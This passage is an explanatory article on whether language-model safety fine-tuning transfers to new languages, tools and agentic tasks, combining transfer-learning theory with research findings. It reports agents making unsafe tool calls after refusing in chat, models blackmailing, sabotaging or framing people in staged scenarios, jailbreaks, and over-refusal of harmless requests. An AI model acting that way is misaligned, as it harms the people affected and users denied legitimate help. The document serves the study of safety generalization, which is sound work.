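# Does safety fine-tuning transfer to new languages, tasks and inputs? The evidence, and what the theory of negative transfer predicts

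## What safety fine-tuning installs and what it means for it to transfer

Developers use safety fine-tuning to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise act safely. It comes late in training and uses few examples compared with the text the model has already processed. Most of the fine-tuning examples have been English chat, but people then use the model in other languages, show it photographs, and connect it to patient databases and payment systems. Whether the trained behaviour carries over to these uses is a question of transfer. Transfer is the effect that training on one kind of input, the source domain, has on behaviour on another kind, the target domain.

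### From text predictor to a model that refuses

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text. They feed a neural network trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and adjust its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained on which questions to refuse.

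Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to example conversations. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. In a safety example, the prompt might ask how to steal a car, and the answer would be a refusal.

Preference training works from comparisons between answers. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which does without the reward model. Its data are triplets of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For each answer, DPO divides the probability assigned by the model in training by the probability assigned by a frozen reference copy. Training raises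 this ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the comparison with the frozen copy keeps the model from drifting far. In the obvious safety triplet, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies, but real data can be less direct. Many of Olmo 3's pairs take the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, which does not guarantee that the preferred answer is safer.

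In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so what the model learns depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a scoring rule that rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. Safety fine-tuning of this sort teaches more than refusal, because the model can also learn to answer the harmless part of a borderline request.

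The Olmo checkpoints show how much these stages change behaviour. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on harmful requests at successive points in its training. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of such requests, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0%, the chat model after SFT to 3.0%, and the final chat model to 3.9%. On a second set, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Nearly all the improvement came by the end of SFT, and DPO reversed some of it.

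### What the examples look like

Safety examples are a small part of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's chat models. Three safety collections supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 SFT prompts, about 5%. In the DPO set, safety prompts are 26,671 of 259,922, about 10%. The SFT set also has 99,987 multilingual prompts and 227,579 tool-use prompts, listed separately from the safety data. The tool-use data do contain refusals, but Ettinger and colleagues describe these as cases where the agent lacks the information or the tool it needs. So the model learns to chat in other languages, call functions and refuse harmful requests from separate data, and whether it refuses harmful requests in another language or while calling a function depends largely on transfer.

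Safety data elsewhere looks similar, as far as outsiders can tell. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 were in English only and 88 consisted of chat prompts. Only 6 consisted of good example conversations meant for training. Most of the datasets are for testing, so these counts are better evidence of what researchers test for than of what companies train on.

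*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence for one company. It reports that nearly all the reinforcement learning used to train Anthropic's Claude 4 models to be harmless consisted of chats with a user, without tools. The chats covered varied topics but mostly shared a format. The user's message contained a harmful request or a jailbreak (wording designed to get round refusals), and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, was short or missing. Anthropic has since made this training more varied.

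### One request, several settings

Suppose a man wants to see his neighbour's hospital record but has no right to. He asks a safety-trained model, in English chat, how to persuade the records office to hand it over. English chat is the source domain, and the model declines.

A user might repeat an English request in Hausa. The meaning and the right answer stay the same, but almost none of the prompt's tokens match those in the English safety examples. The user may also name a local clinic that doesn't appear in those examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tests both changes by translating harmful requests into 60 languages and then, for some, substituting local people, places and organisations. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 chat model fulfilled none of the original English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 showed the opposite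 pattern, fulfilling 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation.

A new input form changes how a request is delivered, though the language may stay the same. For example, a man photographs a hospital letter he found in his neighbour's post and types, "How do I get the rest of this?" Neither the question nor the letter is harmful alone, but together they are a request for someone else's private medical information. Speech is also a new input form, as is text that puts the request in a role-play or an unusual format.

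A new task changes more. Suppose the model works as an assistant inside the hospital, with a function that retrieves patient records, and the man asks it to fetch the file. The harm would now come from a function call instead of advice, so a written refusal does not prevent it if the model makes the call anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matched requests of this kind in healthcare, finance, education and law, once as plain chat and once with tools. In chat, the models each refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools, each made unsafe calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat.

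Agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools over several steps, can also involve no harmful request. The hospital tells its assistant to reduce unpaid bills, and among the files the assistant finds a diagnosis that would embarrass a debtor. Nobody has asked it to threaten anyone, so it has no harmful request to refuse. It has to decide on its own not to use the diagnosis as a threat, and a model whose safety examples were all refusals has seen little that resembles this.

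New languages, tasks and input forms are all domain shifts, or differences between source and target. A new language or input form mostly changes the inputs, while an agentic task changes both the inputs and what counts as the right response. In practice these shifts combine, as when someone speaks to an agent in Hausa and shows it a photograph.

### Scoring safe behaviour

The basic measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Many papers call it the attack success rate, others the unsafe rate or the refusal failure rate. Usually a second language model judges each answer, and the results depend heavily on its instructions. Latif and colleagues score the final answer separately from the visible reasoning before it, because a model can spell out dangerous instructions while reasoning and then decline. They also warn that absolute rates from different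 judges are not interchangeable, which is a reason to trust comparisons within a study more than those between studies.

An answer can lack harmful content without being a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusing a request because it is harmful from being unable to carry it out. If a chat model replies "I have no access to patient records, but here is how you would get in", the paper attributes the lack of access to a limitation and counts the reply as a non-refusal.

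For agents, researchers can score the actions directly. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 rules, each a short program that inspects a function call. One kind of rule flags calls that ask for protected data, such as health information. AgentHarm, a widely used test of harmful agent tasks, gives each run a harm score from 0 to 1 using a rubric for that task. As *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a separate check looks for refusals anywhere in the run, since an agent may stop only after several calls. The harm score reflects skill as well as willingness, so an agent that lacks the skill to finish a task will look safer than it is.

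To test how a model behaves when no one makes a harmful request, researchers stage scenarios that give it a goal and an unethical way to reach it, then count the runs in which it acts unethically. Kutasov and colleagues averaged results from three such scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime) and found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Developers can train on near copies of these tests, which turns the target into another source, so a lower score is no longer good evidence of transfer. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model this way, the measured rate fell but misbehaviour on held-out tests did not.

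### Why one number is not enough

Two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, both had their safety training in English, and both fulfil 4% of harmful requests in Swahili. When given harmless Swahili requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds or how to get one's own medical file, Alder refuses 5% and Birch refuses 60%. Birch's low compliance rate is a by-product of refusing most Swahili requests that look remotely suspicious. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, distinguishes the two models.

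Real models come close to this pair. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, open models from Alibaba and OpenAI, each fulfilled 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless counterparts and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. Human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so both refusal rates may be too high, but labelling errors can't easily explain a ninefold difference between models given the same prompts. Agents have a similar problem. Cohere's Command R7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls among the five models tested by Gupta and colleagues, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It was also slow to use tools on harmless requests.

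Alder's good record in Swahili may have causes other than its English safety training. Testing this requires a twin, a model with the same pretraining and instruction-following training but no safety examples. If Alder's twin fulfils 50% of the harmful Swahili requests, the English safety training lowered the rate by 46 points in a language it didn't cover. Suppose Birch's twin fulfils 4%, the same as Birch, because its pretraining included very little Swahili and its answers are useless. Safety training then had no effect on Birch's compliance rate in Swahili. If the twin fulfilled only 1%, Birch's 4% would mean that safety training had raised the rate.

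Before any safety fine-tuning, the Olmo base model already avoided giving unsafe answers to 61% of SORRY-Bench requests. A tester who saw that score in a new domain, and had no base model for comparison, might well mistakenly credit it to safety training.

A base model is an imperfect comparison because post-training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a model that follows instructions better can also give more help with harmful requests. One version of Olmo 3 that went from the base model straight to reinforcement learning on a general set of tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the same requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Latif and colleagues caution that such versions differ in several respects at once, but the figure suggests that comparing with the base model may understate the effect of the safety examples. A cleaner experiment would leave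 out only the safety examples. Ettinger and colleagues ran something like this on the earlier Olmo 2, training with and without an added portion of safety data, but the scores they published from it are for general abilities such as mathematics and coding.

Much of the literature instead measures how a single model's behavior differs between two settings. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests with images, and all 11 refused less often when they could use tools such as zooming and text recognition. The average rate of failing to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gupta and colleagues call the gap they found between chat and tools a transfer failure. Both results show that refusal is weaker in the new setting, but they can't show how much of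 the remaining refusal comes from safety training in the old one, because neither study included a model without that training.

Kutasov and colleagues make the missing comparison in some of their experiments. They trained a base model on machine-written documents and stories about an AI that behaves well, gave it ordinary chat training, and compared it with a model trained without the documents. In the best case, the blackmail rate in the staged scenario was 19% with the documents and 65% without them. Since the stories were not about blackmail, the difference is a fair measure of transfer.

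Transfer-learning theory measures transfer as the difference between the error rates of the safety-trained model and its twin. If a model with English safety training guards the neighbour's record in Hausa more reliably than its twin does, transfer is positive, even if the model still gives way more often than it does in English. If the two behave about alike, transfer is absent. Kutasov and colleagues explain Claude 4's blackmail in roughly this way. They say that the safety training did not reach agentic situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. Transfer is negative if the safety-trained model does worse than the twin, either by handing over records the twin would have withheld or by refusing a patient who asks in Hausa for his own file when the twin would have helped him.

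## Negative transfer: the definition and what it predicts for safety training

In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others. They had people estimate the areas of rectangles, told them the true area after each guess, and then tested them on other shapes. Most improved less on the other shapes than on rectangles, and some did not improve at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks have elements in common, and added that improving at one task can make a person worse at another.

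Later experiments showed that negative transfer occurs when a familiar cue requires a new response. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers had people memorise pairs of words, then a second list that kept the first word of each pair but changed the second. Someone who has learned to answer "table" with "river" and must now answer "candle" learns the new pair slowly because the old answer interferes. Similarly, a driver used to a manual gearbox may reach for the clutch in an automatic car.

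Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005), in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, brought the question to machine learning with a program that predicted whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. Twenty-one people supplied 3,966 examples. For each target person, the program learned from between 2 and 32 of that person's own decisions, plus all the decisions of someone else. Adding the other person's decisions made the program more accurate when the two people behaved alike and less accurate when they behaved differently. Both effects shrank as the target person supplied more examples. Pan and Yang (2010), in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, observed that most methods assumed that the source and target were related, and listed avoiding negative transfer as an open problem.

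### The negative transfer gap

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the idea into a quantity that one can measure. Their negative transfer gap is

R_T(A(S, T)) − R_T(A(∅, T))

S is the labelled data from the source domain, and T is the target-domain data used in training, with or without labels. A is the training algorithm, so A(S, T) is the model trained on both sets, and A(∅, T) is the model the same algorithm produces without source data (∅ is the empty set). R_T is the risk on the target, meaning the average penalty for wrong answers there. If every wrong answer has a penalty of one and every right answer a penalty of zero, the risk is the error rate. Transfer is negative when the gap is above zero and positive when it is below zero.

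For safety fine-tuning, S is the set of English safety examples and A(∅, T) is the twin. A model can answer wrongly by fulfilling a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

The formula uses the same algorithm on both sides to isolate the effect of the source data. Wang and colleagues considered comparing the model with the best one anybody could train on target data alone, but a model can do worse than that just because its algorithm is poor, even if the source data did no harm. Comparing the best algorithm with source data to the best without would make negative transfer impossible by definition, because an algorithm is free to ignore the source data, so the best result with it is never worse than the best without. Negative transfer is therefore always partly a failure of the training method, since another method could have ignored the source data, however misleading it was.

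### A worked example

Suppose safety fine-tuning teaches a model one crude rule, to refuse any request containing the word "poison". An otherwise identical model without this rule answers everything. Both models receive requests that mention poison in general English chat, at a pest-control company's help desk, and in chat in another language. Both understand the other language well enough to answer, but the rule never applies there because it depends on the English word.

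| Requests mentioning poison | Share that are harmful | Twin's error | Safety-trained model's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English chat (source) | 90% | 90% | 10% | −80 points |
| English pest-control help desk | 10% | 10% | 90% | +80 points |
| Chat in another language | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

In English chat, the twin is wrong about every harmful request, and the safety-trained model is wrong only about the 10% of requests that are harmless. Following the same rule at the help desk, the safety-trained model turns away 90 of every 100 customers who ask about rat bait, so transfer is negative. In the other language, the two models behave identically, so safety training had no effect. The safety-trained model has a 90% error rate both there and at the help desk, but its safety training caused the errors only at the help desk.

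As with the hypothetical Birch, the low harmful compliance rate at the help desk, here zero, is a by-product of over-refusal.

The table counts both kinds of error as equally bad, which few people would accept. At the help desk, the crude rule prevents 10 harmful answers but causes 90 needless refusals. If a harmful answer is more than nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the gap there drops below zero and the rule does more good than harm. So whether transfer is negative can depend on how bad we judge each kind of error to be, as well as on how the model behaves.

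### What widens the gap

Wang and colleagues find that negative transfer depends on the algorithm, the divergence between the joint distributions of source and target, and the amount of labelled target data. A joint distribution covers inputs paired with their right answers, so two domains can diverge in what people ask, in what the right answer is, or both.

They used photographs of office objects in 31 categories. To vary the divergence, they distorted a chosen share of the source photographs with noise and rotation, and gave random labels to the same share. In one test, the source was Amazon product photographs, the target was digital camera photographs, and 10% of the target's training photographs had labels. The gap was −28.4 percentage points with clean source data, and rose to −4.4 with 30% corruption, +1.2 with 70% and +18.4 with 90%.

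Wrong labels seem to have caused most of the harm. In another test, the source was webcam photographs, and 30% of the target photographs had labels. Corrupting 90% of the images and 90% of the labels produced a gap of +8.2 points. When Wang and colleagues instead distorted every image but left the labels correct, the gap was −6.5, so the source data still helped. This is a favourable case because webcam and camera photographs are already much alike. Still, the pattern matches the worked example, where unfamiliar inputs left the model no worse than its twin and a change in the right answer caused the harm.

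Labelled target data help an algorithm work out which parts of the source to disregard, but they also improve the model trained without the source, which makes that model harder to beat. With no labelled target data, the target-only model in the Amazon test was right about 3% of the time, roughly what guessing among 31 categories achieves. Using even a source with 90% corruption raised accuracy by 9.7 points. Wang and colleagues therefore remark that negative transfer is unlikely when the target has no labels, because the baseline is so weak that almost anything learned from the source is an improvement. Once half the target photographs had labels, the target-only model was right about 89% of the time, and using even clean Amazon photographs lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

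The sign of the gap could depend on the algorithm. In the Amazon test, with 70% corruption and a few labelled target photographs, the gap was +20.5 points for an older statistical method and −7.2 for a neural method that also generates images. A third method's gap fell from +2.3 to −8.5 when Wang and colleagues added a filter that gives less weight to source examples unlike the target.

### A limit on error in the new domain

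Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier trained in the source can do in the target:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, which for refusal is the model's rule for when to refuse and when to answer. ε_T(h) is its error in the target, and ε_S(h) is its error in the source, the share of English chat requests that it wrongly refuses or wrongly answers. Safety fine-tuning reduces ε_S(h).

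The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on the rules the model might have learned. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of rules. For example, two refusal rules might agree on every English request but disagree on half of the Hausa ones. English tests can't distinguish between them, so the model's Hausa error could be much higher than its English error. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled requests from both domains.

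The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule available to the model could reach. It is large when no one refusal policy suits both places. A public chatbot should perhaps decline to give lethal doses of common drugs, while a hospital's assistant must give them to the pharmacist. A rule that can't tell the two settings apart will fail in one of them. (The published theorem has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

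In the worked example, λ is the large term in the bound for the help-desk failure, and the divergence is the large term for the other-language failure. This assumes that the model's rules can depend only on whether the English word is present. The chat and help-desk requests all contain the word, so the divergence between them is zero. But any such rule either refuses all of these requests or answers all of them. Either policy is wrong 10% of the time in one place and 90% in the other, so λ, the sum of the two errors, is 100%. For the other language, the word appears in every source request and in no target request, so half the divergence is 100%, but λ is only 20%, because refusing everything would be wrong 10% of the time in each place.

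Adding the 10% source error gives limits of 110% and 130%, which guarantee nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. Ben-David and colleagues had a similar problem with their own data, and used the bound to identify which quantities matter, not to forecast error. A simpler theorem in the same paper gives a tighter limit for the help desk because it includes a direct measure of how much the right answers differ between the two settings. A request with the word is harmful 90% of the time in chat and 10% of the time at the help desk, a difference of 80 points. Adding the source error gives a limit of 90%, which equals the model's actual error at the help desk.

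Both theorems bound the error of the safety-trained model, but neither compares it with the error of a twin. The bounds therefore cannot distinguish absent transfer from negative transfer, which requires the gap between the two errors.

A real model can take account of the whole request, and a rule that does so could tell a gardener from a poisoner in both settings, which would lower λ. But a larger set of possible rules also contains more pairs that agree in English chat and disagree elsewhere, so the divergence rises. And if "poison" nearly always signals harm in the training data, the crude rule already scores 90% there, and only the remaining tenth of examples can train the model to use a finer one.

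### Five predictions for safety training

This theory is not about refusal, so the predictions below are inferences from it, and experiments can contradict each of them. They assume that refusal is a learned behaviour like any other, and do not rely on the claim that safety is inherently harder to transfer than skill.

1. Safety training should help in a new domain where source and target share the cues of harm, and the help should shrink with distance. A cue need not be a word. It could be an internal representation of meaning that several languages have in common, in which case the rule would survive translation. Ben-David and colleagues found the expected pattern in a simpler task, judging whether product reviews were favourable. Classifiers that learned from products less like clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. Equal protection in near and distant domains, with twins that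 comply equally often in both, would count against this prediction.

2. Where the model does not recognise the cues, transfer should be absent, not negative. Harmful compliance should then stay at about the twin's level. A classifier that has learned from book reviews will miss much of the vocabulary people use to praise a deep fryer, but missing a word of praise is different from taking it for an insult. It follows that a high harmful compliance rate in a low-resource language is not by itself evidence of negative transfer. There is one exception. Fine-tuning data also contain harmless requests with helpful answers, and a model could learn from them to help whenever the familiar cues are missing. If its twin was more hesitant, safety training would then have raised harmful compliance.

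3. Where the cues appear but the right response differs, transfer should be negative and show up as over-refusal. This is the driver reaching for the clutch. It should be most common in work that uses alarming vocabulary for ordinary purposes, such as toxicology, computer security or nursing. The harmful compliance rate in these fields should look excellent.

4. A little target data should close much of the gap between a model's error in the new domain and its error in the old one. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives weight α to target examples and 1 − α to source examples. The part of the bound that comes from the difference between the domains is then (1 − α)(½d + λ), which shrinks as the weight moves to the target. The cost is noise, because a few examples are an unreliable guide. In the worked example, a modest number of answered questions about rat bait could teach the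 exception, and a modest number of refusals in the other language could attach the rule to a new word. The negative transfer gap may behave differently, because a twin with the same target examples improves too. In the Amazon test with 90% corruption, labelling 10% of the target photographs raised accuracy from 12.9% to 32.3%, yet the gap went from −9.7 to +18.4 points.

5. The training method should matter as well as the distance. Two models with the same refusal rate in English could then behave quite differently in Hausa or with tools. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It analyses regression with two related tasks and a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. When the tasks overlap only partly, the weights that suit the source are too large as a starting point for the target, so the best penalty for transfer is heavier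 than the best for the source. If something similar holds for refusal, the training that scores best on English chat is not the one that carries over best.

### Where the analogy strains

The theory was developed for models that have no information about the target until they are trained on target data. A language model, however, has already learned from text in many languages and professions before its first safety example. The remark by Wang and colleagues about weak baselines therefore applies only to harmful requests, where a twin that fulfils most of them leaves safety training little room to do damage. On harmless requests, the twin may already be nearly perfect, and every refusal that safety training adds is a loss. Negative transfer can therefore worsen over-refusal much more than harmful compliance, even in a domain with no safety examples. The room for damage also depends on the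 twin, since even the Olmo base model avoided unsafe answers to most harmful requests.

Because language models start with so much skill, some researchers now use a model's performance before fine-tuning as the baseline for negative transfer. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in models with under a billion parameters, defines negative transfer as a drop in performance after fine-tuning, often to below the model's original score. This definition measures forgetting, and if applied to safety, it would mix the effect of the safety examples with that of instruction training, as a comparison with the base model does.

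*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the pretrained model as its baseline. Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation, fine-tuning on one task generally made the model worse at the other. The loss was greater when the two tasks shared more internal components, and freezing those components during fine-tuning recovered part of it. This complicates the idea of common elements, because shared components can hurt performance as well as help it. The result fits the third prediction if the two tasks use the same components in different ways. It may not extend to refusal in two languages, because those tasks are more alike than translation and sentiment analysis.

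Distance is a bigger problem, because the first prediction depends on it and there is no agreed way to measure it for language models. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) lists several candidates, including the difference between average features, the correlation between features, and how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart. It warns that the most popular measure, which compares average features, ignores the right answers and may fail where they differ between domains. For example, this measure could rate the pest-control help desk as very close to English chat. *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* (Cody and Beling, 2021) proposes another notion of distance as part of a general framework. The distance between languages is also hard to measure. Languages could be ranked by shared vocabulary, by the amount of text in pretraining or by the similarity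 of the model's activations, and these rankings may not agree.

A better measure of similarity may not be enough to predict transfer. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that simple similarity between source and target often failed to explain how fine-tuned language models transferred. Less obvious properties of the source data, such as answer length and label imbalance, had large effects. Label imbalance is especially relevant to safety data, since a dataset made up mostly of refusals is imbalanced.

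*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) found pairs of tasks in which training on one helped the other but not the reverse. An ordinary distance between tasks cannot explain this, because it is the same in both directions. The evidence conflicts on whether the model also matters. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) fine-tuned models on one task in one language and tested them on others. Llama 3 had fewer severe losses than Gemma 3 or Qwen 2.5, and performance in Hindi was more easily harmed than performance in Italian. But *A helps B while B hurts A* found the same pattern of help and harm across two model families and a 53-fold range of model sizes, and the pattern changed only with the training corpus.

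The same paper suggests measuring transfer directly instead of relying on distance. It used about two dozen fine-tuning runs to map which tasks help or hurt which others, and the map predicted results on new mixtures with less than half the error of a baseline that ignored the mixture. No comparable map exists for refusal across languages and tools. Until one does, the second and third predictions are easier to test than the first because they don't require ranking domains. Testing them only requires checking whether the model recognises the cue and whether the right response has changed.

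## Arguments that safe behaviour transfers less well than skill

The five predictions assume that refusal transfers like any other learned behaviour. Several researchers think refusal transfers less well than skills such as arithmetic or translation, but they disagree about whether the training data or safe behaviour itself is the cause.

### The coverage argument

The simplest explanation is that safety training is narrower than pretraining. Pretraining text comes in many languages and formats and deals with almost every subject, and a model gains some skill in all of them. The safety training data is tiny by comparison, so a model may be able to answer a harmful request in a form that its safety examples never included.

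"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) examined why jailbreak prompts could still draw harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 after extensive safety training. One explanation was "mismatched generalization", where safety training does not carry over to inputs that the model is otherwise able to handle. The other was "competing objectives", where a model's abilities and its safety goals conflict. The researchers doubted that making models larger would solve either problem, and argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model itself. The difficulty of generalizing also arises without an attacker. OpenAI has since observed that the more uses people find for AI, the harder it becomes to train a model for every situation it will meet.

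The coverage argument predicts absent transfer where the safety examples run out. It also suggests a remedy, which is more varied safety data.

But training can also improve skills on tasks it didn't cover. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes four abilities that office work and software engineering both require, including keeping track of a goal and checking results. In one of its examples of failure, an agent put back a course that broke a constraint the agent had already identified. Safe behaviour also involves keeping to constraints. If training on office work can improve programming, the coverage argument is incomplete without a further reason why training a model to refuse in English chat should not improve its conduct elsewhere.

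### Learning from a safe teacher

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the right way to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than the right way to simply complete it. If so, a model could learn to be perfectly safe on every training task and still do badly on a new one.

Each student learns by imitating a teacher's actions on a set of tasks. One student copies a safe teacher, and another copies an "unsafe" teacher that does the same tasks but ignores safety. Both students then face tasks they did not see in training. Safety means avoiding forbidden situations, coping with trouble, or both.

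Slutzky and colleagues measure imitation error, the distance between what the student does and what its teacher would do in the same position. They do not compare the students' task success, because safety requirements can change how much success is possible.

### Why the safe controller can be harder to predict

The theory concerns a system whose state is a list of numbers, such as a machine's deviations from where it should be. At each step,

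x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

Here x_t is the state, u_t is the agent's action and w_t is a disturbance. A determines how much of a deviation persists, while B and D determine the effects of the action and the disturbance. The agent incurs a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu at every step, where Q sets the penalty for each deviation and R the penalty for acting. Q defines the task, so a new task changes how heavily each deviation is penalised but leaves A, B and D the same.

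For each task, the best policy multiplies the state by a matrix K(Q), called the controller. If disturbances are random and the goal is the lowest average cost, the best controller is the linear-quadratic regulator, K_unsafe(Q). The safe controller, K_safe(Q), instead minimises the cost under the worst possible disturbances of limited total size, which engineers call H∞-robustness.

A student that knows the right controller for some tasks has to estimate it for the others. How far wrong it can go depends on how quickly the controller changes from task to task. The Lipschitz constant measures the fastest such change:

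Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ over all pairs of tasks

If the constant is 2, two tasks that differ by 0.1 have controllers that differ by at most 0.2. If it is 100, the controllers could differ by up to 10, so you can infer little about one from the other.

A one-number system shows why safety can raise the constant. Suppose half of any deviation persists to the next step, actions and disturbances add directly to the state, and acting has a cost weight of one. The task is then a single number q, the cost weight on deviation. Solving for the two controllers gives the share of the current deviation that each one removes:

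| Cost of deviation, q | Ordinary controller | Safe controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Random pushes partly cancel out, so the ordinary controller can correct gently. The worst disturbance pushes the same way at every step, and without correction the deviation builds up to twice the size of each push. Correction then helps more, and the safe controller's correction rises faster with q. Between q = 0.10 and q = 0.25, it grows by 0.30, five times as much as the ordinary controller's. The safe controller's Lipschitz constant is 2, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary controller.

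Slutzky and colleagues prove a general version:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

‖A‖ is the largest share of a deviation that can persist for a step, ‖B‖ is the largest effect an action can have, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when the penalty on acting is small. The factor α is at most 1, and is highest when deviations persist most in the direction where actions are also most effective and least penalised. With the values used in one of the paper's simulations, the multiplier is about 0.24/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller's constant is at least 4.9 times the ordinary controller's. If ‖A‖ is 0.35, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.7 times, so the safe controller could still be easier to predict. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even where the theorem's conditions did not hold.

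However, a Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest part of a relationship. In the one-number system, the safe controller stops changing once q reaches 0.25, because it already cancels everything that would persist. It is therefore easier to predict than the ordinary controller over most of the range up to q = 1. Whether the steep part matters depends on how many tasks fall in it and how closely the training tasks cover it, so the theorem needs experimental support.

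### The three experiments

The first experiment used the linear system with ten-number states. One version gave a neural network the exact controller for each of 64,000 training tasks, while the other gave it only sample actions from 800 tasks.

In the second experiment, a network flew a simulated quadcopter to target positions, 30 seen in training and 10 new. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes. Another had learned to fly against an adversarial force of up to a fifth of the aircraft's weight.

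The third experiment trained a language model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, to operate customer-management software through a text-based browser. Its teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted with or without seven safety rules. One rule required a warning before saving personal information, and another required a warning before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The student model was never given the rules and had to learn them from the teacher's actions. It trained on 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account, and was then tested on 6 new kinds.

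| Experiment | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, exact controllers | Safe | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| | Unsafe | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Linear system, sample actions | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (forbidden cubes) | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe (hostile force) | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
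| | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference from the teacher relative to the size of the teacher's output, multiplied by 10,000, so an error of 1,266 is about 13%. For customer management, the error is the share of actions that do not exactly match the teacher's.

The safe student did worse on new tasks in every experiment, although both students had usually learned their training tasks about equally well. In some larger linear systems, the safe student also did worse on the training tasks. With states of twenty numbers and exact controllers, its training error was 188, compared with 46 for the other student. Part of its difficulty there was therefore in learning the safe controller, not only in transferring it to new tasks.

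The gap is much smaller for the language model, and the scoring may explain part of it. A warning is a free-text message, so a student that gives the right warning in different words gets no credit. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra steps that the rules required. If the safe student got all of these wrong on new tasks and otherwise did as well as the other student, its error would be about 27%, close to the actual 25.9%. The safe student may therefore have left out most of the warnings, or it may have given them in its own words.

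### From controllers to language models

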